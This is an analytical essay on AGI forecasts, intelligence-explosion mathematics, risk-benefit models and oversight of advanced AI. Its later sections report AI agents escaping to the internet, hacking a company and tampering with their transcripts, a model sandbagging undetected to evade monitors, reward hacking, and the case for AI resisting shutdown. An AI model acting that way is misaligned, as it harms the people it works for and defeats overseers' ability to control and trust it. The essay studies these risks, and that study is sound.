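The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, although the questions are almost equivalent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task could also do every occupation. Researchers evidently answer differently when they picture whole jobs. In the group's survey a year earlier, the first date was 2060. The averages change too much with the wording and the year to identify a decade. For both questions, researchers had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which is close to Chalmers's "absent defeaters".

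The Forecasting Research Institute's midpoint of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance that a midpoint represents gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so an unconditional midpoint would be later. The superforecasters' conditional date was 2047.

Even a single forecasting site can give several dates. Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI, which must pass a few written and game-playing tests, and another about a system that must also assemble a model car. Its users have generally expected the second system to arrive several years after the first.

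Differences in definition explain only a small part of the gap between 2028 and 2050. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the December 2025 version of the AI Futures model had superintelligence arriving about three years after the Automated Coder. If that interval still held, Kokotajlo's mid-2028 forecast would imply superintelligence in the second half of 2031, and a superintelligence would easily meet the panel's definition of AGI. On his group's assumptions, definitions therefore account for about three of the 22 years, and the other 19 come from a disagreement about what happens once AI can write software unaided. Definitions matter much less to people who expect an intelligence explosion, since it would carry AI past most of the thresholds in the table within a few years.

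Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes depend mainly on people's general beliefs about how technology develops, and only slightly on technical knowledge of AI. One of their examples is Vinge, who said in 1983 that he was surer that a singularity would come than of how it would come about. Their argument fits the 19 years quite well, but they go too far if they mean that evidence about AI hardly matters, because Kokotajlo changed his date by more than a year within a few months when new measurements came out. Measurements can change a forecast a good deal, even if they seldom change the forecaster's general view of how technology develops.

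### Forecasts that moved both ways

In *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent, both within 2027. Eight months after publishing it, the AI Futures Project released a model whose typical values were May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. According to 一色, the new model allowed more for electricity shortages, delays in building data centres and limited chip supply. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, but by April 2026 he had moved it up to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened slightly again.

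The April revision had two main ingredients. After METR published new data, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the horizon starts at three hours, METR's figure for Mythos Preview, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three years takes about 11 doublings, or five years at the old pace. Reaching one year takes 9.4, or a little over three years at the new pace. The two changes bring the date forward by almost two years, and one of them is a judgment about how good a model seemed. (The group's model allows the doubling time to shrink, which makes its own dates earlier than these.)

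Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimate how fast uplift minus 1 is doubling and extend that trend to the level of an Automated Coder. Uplift is a closer measure of the event than time horizon, but the method needs a reliable starting value. The forecast needs about three and a half fewer doublings if it starts from the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported instead of METR's twofold estimate of the company's speed-up.

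Forecasters can also check a scenario against what has happened since. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they provisionally raised this to 75% in July. Counting from April 2025, the scenario's climb to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the original pace, and from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%. The February estimate ranged from 58% to 84% depending on how they combined the predictions, which would put the end of the scenario anywhere from the end of 2029 to mid-2028. Before allowing for any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates later.

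In October, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Most of the people who had overestimated it were company leaders, and they were only slightly off. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. He isn't a neutral judge, because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he rates his own forecasts as too slow as well.

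Todd's result is a good reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier. It's hard to say by how much, because someone who underestimated AI progress over 18 months could still be right that the last and hardest parts will take decades.

### A distribution instead of a date

Better measurements of the feedback loop would narrow most of these ranges, but some uncertainty might remain even with perfect measurements. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) modify the growth equation that Chan and colleagues used, in which the growth rate of software quality $A$ is proportional to $A^{\varepsilon}$, so that improvements arrive at random. They stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

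In their model, each improvement multiplies $A$ by $1+h$. The wait for the next one is random, with an average proportional to $A^{-\varepsilon}$, and an improvement is no more likely in the next hour because people have already waited a long time for it. Chan and colleagues' averages give $\varepsilon = 0.39$. If each improvement adds 10%, the arrival rate rises by a factor of $1.1^{0.39} \approx 1.038$ every time, so the average wait shrinks by about 3.6%. At a starting pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the first wait averages 19 days. The whole infinite series of waits then averages

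$$\frac{19 \text{ days}}{1 - 1/1.038} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

counted from the moment when AI does all the research. An explosion is certain if $r$ is above 1 and impossible if it isn't, exactly as in the equation without randomness. The date, however, now depends on luck and on the size of the improvements:

| Each improvement adds | Average time to blow-up | Range containing 90% of outcomes |
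|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

Long and short waits average out when progress comes in many small steps, but a single slow start can delay everything when it comes in a few large ones. Nobody knows which row is most realistic, because researchers have no agreed way to count improvements. Real improvements also vary in size, which makes the date less predictable than it would be with equal steps and the same average wait. In one family of unequal step sizes that Li and colleagues work out, the standard deviation would be about 19% of the average wait, compared with 14% for equal steps of 10%.

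Even for forecasters who know all the parameters exactly, uncertainty about the date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. Each improvement speeds up all later ones by the same factor, so the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. In the row for doublings, the average wait at the start is 19 months, with a range of about 10 to 32 months. When the average wait has fallen to 19 days, the range is about 10 to 32 days. This assumes that the time already spent waiting doesn't help predict when the next improvement will come, which would be false if researchers could see a breakthrough coming. Forecasters who don't yet know the parameters can still become more precise by learning them.

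Uncertainty about $\varepsilon$ can make the average wait infinite even when an explosion is certain. Without randomness, the wait is $T^* = 1/(\varepsilon g)$, where $g$ is the starting growth rate. That is about 17 months for $\varepsilon = 0.39$, 14 years for 0.039 and 139 years for 0.0039. The wait is finite for every positive $\varepsilon$, but the average is infinite if $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily close to zero and the probability density there doesn't fall to zero.

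Li and colleagues calculate this for a spread of $r$ chosen to match one of the published intervals, 0.73 to 2.09. This spread gives a 74% chance that $r$ exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. For large $t$, the chance of waiting longer than $t$ months is about $8.7/t$, so each doubling of the horizon adds about six months to the average wait, which grows without limit.

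The average date in a forecast can be infinitely far away even when there is an even chance of an explosion within a year and a half. The average is therefore a bad way to summarise these forecasts. The median, or the probability for each decade, is far more informative.

All these waits begin at full automation, and forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will reach it. A range of a few months either side of 17 is small by comparison, but it matters because it would remain even if everyone agreed on the parameters and the starting date.

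### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Even if nobody can predict the date of an explosion, it might be possible to recognise one once it has begun. Li and colleagues imagine an observer in an ideal position, who sees each improvement as it arrives and knows the starting rate. The arrival rate either stays constant or rises from the start by a factor of $e^{\ell}$ with each improvement, where $\ell = \varepsilon \ln(1+h)$ is known in advance. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer decides once which of the two is happening.

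By the $k$-th improvement, the logarithms of the two rates differ by $k\ell$, and the evidence from one wait grows with the square of that difference. Over $n$ waits the evidence adds up to roughly $\ell^2 n^3/3$. When $\ell$ is small, the number needed is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{12\,z^2}{\ell^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error in either direction. With improvements of 10% and $\varepsilon = 0.39$, $\ell$ is 0.0372 and the formula gives 28.6, or 29 improvements. An exact calculation gives 30.

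By the thirtieth improvement, software is about 17 times as good and the pace has tripled. This takes about 11 months on average, and in nine cases out of ten the blow-up is then 4.4 to 6.9 months away. If the observer decided as soon as the pace had doubled, after about 19 improvements, the chance of error would be nearly one in five. Smaller steps help because they provide more information about the pace. With steps of 1%, the observer needs 130 improvements but still has about ten months left. If each improvement makes the software twice as good, nine are enough, but by then less than three months probably remain.

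Real observers lack most of these advantages. If they don't know the starting rate, they probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, or roughly 46 in the 10% case, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this figure. If they don't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to show up in the sample. Observers who check after every improvement also have more chances to raise a false alarm, and those who don't know when the acceleration began have to estimate that too.

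Improvements are also hard to count and date. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting improvements would have to decide whether the release counts as 722, 719, 372 or far fewer, and when each one became useful.

The test also leaves out a one-time jump in pace, which is one way to interpret the doubling METR found at Anthropic. If such a jump came partway through the record, the test would favor acceleration over steady growth, even though no explosion would follow. Ruling out a one-time jump would take many more observations after the pace changed. Real monitors have some information the imaginary observer lacks, such as company logs and interviews with staff, so their task isn't harder in every respect.

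Capability may also never become infinite, in which case there is no date to predict. Li and colleagues prove that if improvements take any fixed time to reach the AI researchers, capability in their model never reaches infinity, which agrees with Ord's conclusion about generation times. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of $A$ eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had improved a hundredfold would reach a ten-thousandfold improvement in a little over half a year. Forecasters who take delays seriously would do better to predict when AI will reach a particular level than when capability will become infinite.

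Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, and this applies even to the ideal observer. In one laboratory, $\varepsilon$ might be 0.39 for the first 30 improvements and then drop below zero because the good ideas have run out. The observer would correctly report acceleration, but no explosion would follow. In another, $\varepsilon$ might be zero for the first 30 improvements and 0.39 afterwards, so the observer would correctly report steady growth shortly before an explosion.

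Ord adds that these models are extremely sensitive near the borderline, while measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy. Most published intervals for $r$ include 1, so current estimates fall in the range where small errors matter most. He thinks it would also help to look at how the returns have been changing and how much each round of improvement can be shortened.

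## Existential threat or transformative opportunity

Someone who recognised an intelligence explosion would still not know whether to welcome it. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, signed it though their companies were racing to build the technology. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls this paradoxical in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

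A person can consistently believe that AI will probably cure most diseases and might kill everyone, because "threat" and "opportunity" describe different possible outcomes of the same event. Building AI while believing this may be reckless, but it isn't a contradiction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) points out that the kind of AI that could raise living standards enormously is also the kind most likely to endanger humanity, so evidence that AI will stay weak makes both outcomes less likely. People disagree about how likely each outcome is, how much each is worth, and who has to bear the risk. For example, a dying cancer patient and a healthy 20-year-old could want different things even if they agreed on every probability.

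### Why an explosion alone settles nothing

In *The Singularity - Overview and Framework* (2012), the philosopher John Danaher separated three claims that people often conflate. His explosion thesis is that each AI system will create a more intelligent successor, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. The unfriendliness thesis is that an AI more intelligent than people is highly likely to have goals opposed to ours, or to act against our goals. The inevitability thesis is that nobody can prevent the creation of such an AI. The strong form of this thesis adds that the AI will have the power to achieve its goals, while a weaker form allows that people may still be able to contain it.

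The three claims together imply catastrophe if the inevitability claim is taken in its strong form. Someone who accepts the unfriendliness thesis but thinks careful research could still produce a friendly AI can be cautiously optimistic. If greater intelligence tends to bring better goals, people should build it as fast as they can. All of these views are compatible with an intelligence explosion. Disaster doesn't require one, though, because machines that surpassed us and then stopped improving could do much of the same harm.

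Danaher put the probability of AI of that kind at about 75% and thought its goals would more likely than not conflict with ours. He was most pessimistic about preventing its development, since people usually build a feasible technology if it gives them an advantage.

His scheme leaves out an AI that faithfully serves one government or company, though he comes close to covering this case when he asks who "us" refers to. Such an AI would be friendly to its owner but could be a disaster for everybody else, so avoiding an unfriendly AI is not enough for a good outcome.

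### From arbitrary goals to the pursuit of power

The usual argument for expecting superintelligent machines to be unfriendly starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that arbitrarily high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding means to an end, so a machine could be brilliant at research and still pursue something worthless. The thesis implies that high intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. However, it only concerns which minds are possible. Most possible minds might well have goals opposed to ours, but as Danaher notes, this proves little unless every possible mind is equally likely to be built.

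The next step is the instrumental convergence thesis, that some subgoals help with a wide range of final goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system that only wants to prove theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or pay for computers. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't prove anything afterward. A system capable enough to act on such reasons might compete with people for resources and control.

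Bales and colleagues break the argument into four steps, which explain why AI would seek power, why it would get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy such a system. They suggest that developers might deploy it because they don't take the danger seriously, fear losing a race, or are deceived by a system that behaves well until its release. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 41%. To be 95% sure of catastrophe by this route, one would have to be nearly 99% sure of each step, though other routes would add to the total risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whom they cite, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%.

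Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept orthogonality when intelligence means only skill at finding means to a goal. But they argue that only a system with a richer kind of intelligence could threaten humanity, and that such a system would also examine its goals and try to make them ethically coherent. Bales and colleagues reply convincingly that humans have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals this way. As *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains, a machine that discovered the true morality might also still kill us. If pleasure were the only good, the machine would have moral reasons to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

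In practice, the outcome depends on which goals training produces. In one boat-racing video game, designers rewarded an AI system for scoring points, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of trying to win the race. Another research team trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields and kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. These experiments show that designers can fail to give a system the goal they intended. But neither system sought power, and steering a boat in circles is very different from resisting being switched off.

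There are also doubts about particular subgoals. Peter Salib argues that an AI might refuse to improve itself because it couldn't be sure that its improved successor would share its goals. If he is right, machines might not start an intelligence explosion on their own, but a company could still tell them to start one. Eric Drexler thinks people can build very capable AI that has no goals of its own in the relevant sense. He may be right, but companies still have a reason to build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful for complicated work. Bales and colleagues conclude that the debate is unsettled. That seems right, and this uncertainty is enough reason to take the danger seriously.

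### What people could gain, and three ways to lose it

Jones supposes that AI might raise economic growth to 10% a year. Incomes would then double about every seven years, compared with every 35 years at the 2% Americans are used to. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that 170,000 people die every day and expects that a superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Chan and colleagues add the possibility of large-scale manufacturing atom by atom.

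They also say that an explosion would bring such benefits forward by years or decades, since AI would eventually help deliver them even at today's pace of progress. The main advantage of an explosion over slower progress is therefore that the benefits arrive sooner, which matters enormously to anyone who would otherwise die in the meantime, but much less to people who haven't been born yet.

Chan and colleagues also describe three kinds of harm. One is that capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and then inject each person. In cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly digital, defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

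People could also lose control of AI systems. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also sabotage the training of its successors. In 2026, OpenAI had about 1,200 of its AI agents complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This is better evidence for instrumental convergence than the boat, since the agents presumably sought access because it would help with the tests.

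The third harm is that AI could weaken the checks on power, even if it never disobeyed anyone. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state that turned a small lead into a decisive one could ignore the others, and rivals who expected this might attack first. Rulers who could automate the work of government would also need cooperation from fewer people.

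Chan and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. AI might surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it does in everything else, which would give society time to respond. Experiments, supply chains and regulations might delay new technology however intelligent its inventors are. But these obstacles would delay the benefits too, perhaps more reliably than the harms. For example, clinical trials would delay a new cancer drug but not someone who wants to release a virus.

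### Near-certain doom, managed risk and ordinary technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard catastrophe as almost certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their position is natural for someone who is nearly sure of all four steps in the argument about power. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, but a ban could also appeal to people who think the risk is far lower and still too high.

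Some people inside the companies are nearly as worried. Klainerman reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These estimates cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, so averaging them would be a mistake.

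Given what Altman and Amodei have said about the technology's dangers, building it makes sense only if they share something like Danaher's cautious optimism and think that careful builders can make the difference. Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and he expects AI to speed up science. Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of the most advanced models. But in *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects an earlier paper by Amodei, along with Bostrom's, as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent. The companies profit from their promises, and even their warnings advertise how powerful their products are. Their arguments may still be right, but this is a reason to check them carefully.

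Danaher also counts Ray Kurzweil among the optimists, who want to bring about an intelligence explosion because it could do people so much good. The boat and the agents at OpenAI give little support to his hope that machines will share our values.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the choice between doom and utopia. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades because factories and institutions were slow to reorganise around it. They expect people to stay in control of AI by limiting what they allow it to do. Their argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals and law firms but weaker for AI companies, where staff handed most of the coding to AI within about a year and where an intelligence explosion would begin.

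Klainerman doubts that an intelligence explosion would happen. He argues that current systems pursue objectives that people supply, and that nobody can say what objective would have led a machine to invent calculus or general relativity. He compares self-improving AI to the creation of life in a laboratory, where biologists can make many of the parts of a cell but haven't made those parts sustain one another.

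The comparison sets too high a standard, because people in the laboratories could keep choosing the direction while AI carried out most of the work. Klainerman may still be right that such a process would produce few new concepts. He also takes some dangers seriously, including people using AI to concentrate power and unintended failures of control. Many of the dangers that Chan and colleagues list would therefore remain even if his skepticism about superintelligence is correct.

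### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones, the economist whose growth equation modellers use for AI research, has tried to put numbers on the trade-off. In his simplest model, a society can use an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate $g$ but has a probability $\delta$ each year of killing everyone. The society should keep using it until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000, so $v$ is roughly 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

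How fast it rises depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. With growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1% a year, people should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but expose them to a one-in-three risk of extinction overall. If the risk is 2% a year, they shouldn't use it at all. The recommendation changes at about 1.7%, and nobody can estimate the annual risk of extinction from AI that precisely. Jones says his own two values are "completely made up".

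If $\gamma$ is 2 and the annual risk is still 1%, using AI is justified for only four and a half years, during which consumption rises 57% and the cumulative chance of extinction reaches 4%.

A second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest probability of extinction that would be worth accepting, assuming that consumption would otherwise grow by 2% a year:

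| If humanity survives, AI brings | $\gamma$ = 1.01 | $\gamma$ = 2 | $\gamma$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With $\gamma = 2$, even infinite wealth adds surprisingly little to the value of life. If today's average consumption is counted as 1, a year of life at consumption $c$ is worth $7 - 1/c$. That is 6 now, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7. A singularity in the economist's sense could therefore raise the value of a year of life by at most a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually deliver most of that.

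The value of longer lives has no such limit in the model. Halving the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, would justify a risk of about 26% when $\gamma$ is 2, even if the economy grew no faster. So the case for taking a large risk depends mainly on medicine, unless people value extra consumption much more than economists usually assume.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With much less discounting and $\gamma = 2$, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't extend lives, because a longer future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Part of the reason for this rise is that Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a population that grows faster forever. The result doesn't depend entirely on this assumption. Jones shows that doubling everyone's lifespan would still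 justify a 50% risk in a population with a constant number of births. But that calculation also counts the doubled population as a benefit, and many people wouldn't.

The rich and the poor should also disagree about whether to use the AI. Suppose both face a 2% risk of extinction each year it runs, and $\gamma$ is 2. A person with average American consumption would refuse to use it at all, while someone who consumes half as much would want to run it for more than five years, accepting a total extinction risk of 10%.

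Jones acknowledges that he leaves out spending on safety, and that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Most people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower every figure in the table.

### When existing people would gain from a launch

Bostrom compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it with a probability $x$ of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

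$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below 97%. The heading of the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls this "acceptable" risk, an unfortunate label for a gamble that most people would refuse. Bostrom himself says that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

The 97% limit on acceptable risk comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Even with the full 1,400 years, discounting future years at 3% lowers the limit to about 44%. Part of the gap between Jones's and Bostrom's headline figures comes from their different death rates. Putting Bostrom's death rate into Jones's model, with 10% growth and $\gamma = 2$, raises the acceptable risk from 29% to about 50%.

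Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. An average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, so waiting pays only while a year of safety research reduces the danger by more than the delay costs. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. That sounds moderate, but the chance of killing everyone at launch would still be about 19%. The same reasoning gives very different answers for people of different ages, if one treats each person's death rate as constant:

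| Years of life left | Best wait, starting from a 50% risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 50% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |

Bostrom likewise concludes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and the healthy. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay for society as a whole.

In his more elaborate models, safety research speeds up once the system exists and people can study it. For example, he assumes that the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months and at 25% a year for the next year. It is then often best to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, or as he puts it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on those assumed rates. It also requires that the builders can study the system without losing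 control of it, and that their competitors let them wait.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and that people will quote it in favour of acceleration whatever its caveats. The reply was that concern for existing people alone may not be the correct view, but that it is reasonable to study one part of a complicated ethics at a time. This is a fair way to do philosophy, but a government can't use the resulting figures to decide when to launch, because most people also care at least somewhat about whether humanity has a future.

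Counting that future changes the answer a lot. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and to increase it if the others are larger, because a superintelligence could remove most of them. Suppose the only aim is human survival, the other risks total 0.1% a year, and a successful launch would end them. With the same 50% starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best delay is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is a little under 1%. If the other risks total 0.5% a year, the best delay falls to 23 years and the risk at launch rises to about 4.5%.

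*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that a larger risk would be rational for people who care mainly about their own survival. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the danger, because such people could respond by launching a system they would otherwise have left alone.

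## Why a singularity would be hard to mitigate

Calculations about the best time to launch a superintelligence assume that somebody can choose the date and cancel the launch if tests go badly. In an intelligence explosion, people would have to notice that a system was going wrong, agree on a response and carry it out before the next system arrived. That would be hard rather than impossible, meaning that some course of action would work but people might not find it or take it in time.

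### Overseers less capable than the system

Companies check a reasoning model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over what appears there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks too.

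Those tests show what Astra can do when told to, but OpenAI reports that Astra's ordinary behaviour has improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra could have received fewer flags because it behaves better or because it is harder for the monitor to catch. OpenAI's separate tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries are better evidence that its behaviour has improved.

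The amount of work to check would also grow. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. If each took 100 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one action in 10,000, people would have 200,000 false alarms to review every day. If one person could review 50 a day, the company would need 4,000 reviewers, which is probably comparable to its whole research staff. Most of the checking would have to go to other AI systems, and Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

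The best reply is that checking work is often much easier than doing it. Nobody needed to be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis to verify the 17-million-line proof, because Lean checks each step mechanically. There is no such program for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy, but researchers are studying a simplified version of the problem, called weak-to-strong training. They let a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one and measure how much of the stronger model's ability survives:

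$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 81% when trained on the weak model's labels, the method has recovered 70% of the gap.

In April 2026, Chan and colleagues at Anthropic set AI systems to work on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. They report that the systems, working on their own, found better solutions than human experts had. This is hopeful, because it suggests that research on oversight might speed up along with other research. But weak-to-strong training suits AI researchers unusually well, because the experimenters have the correct answers and can score every attempt, whereas nobody has the correct answers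 about a superintelligence's intentions. Misaligned AI researchers could also sabotage the work, and people would need good oversight to notice.

Overseers can contain a system without being cleverer than it, provided that they close the gaps before it finds them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in the autumn OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It also reports that an earlier review by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

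People still direct the research. METR's staff found that AI at Anthropic works mainly as an assistant, but they also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express.

### Institutions slower than the process

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At ten times that pace, the same change would have taken less than five months. If a legislature then took two years to pass a law, the systems it regulated would have advanced by the equivalent of 20 years at today's pace since it began.

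Slow institutions can still govern fast processes if they decide in advance how to respond. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day, without waiting for regulators to meet. Chan and colleagues likewise want governments to prepare measures that they can activate as the evidence comes in.

Share prices on an exchange are available at every moment, but AI capability takes much longer to measure. METR spent about 11 weeks inside Anthropic to establish that progress had roughly doubled. At a tenfold pace, 11 weeks would contain more than two years of progress at today's rate, so the assessment would be out of date by the time it was finished. An automatic halt needs a measurement that is also automatic, such as the time between successive models, which a company can get from its own records.

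### Rivals who don't slow down

A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from the pause, while its rivals share in the extra safety and may overtake it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Since Anthropic has presented itself as the cautious company, its policy change is good evidence that voluntary promises weaken under competition.

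Competition also affects how companies design their models. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

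An explosion would give the leader even more to gain from pressing on and the follower even more to fear. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a rival that stayed three months behind on the same path would trail by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

Yet companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI wrote that it kept a significant number of Astra workloads on hold until they met a stricter security standard. In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

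Anthropic went further on 30 November. It had already postponed training its next model to January, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the delay could be longer if the company isn't satisfied with its safeguards by then. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model. In future, it will wait 14 days before letting any new advanced model help build its successors.

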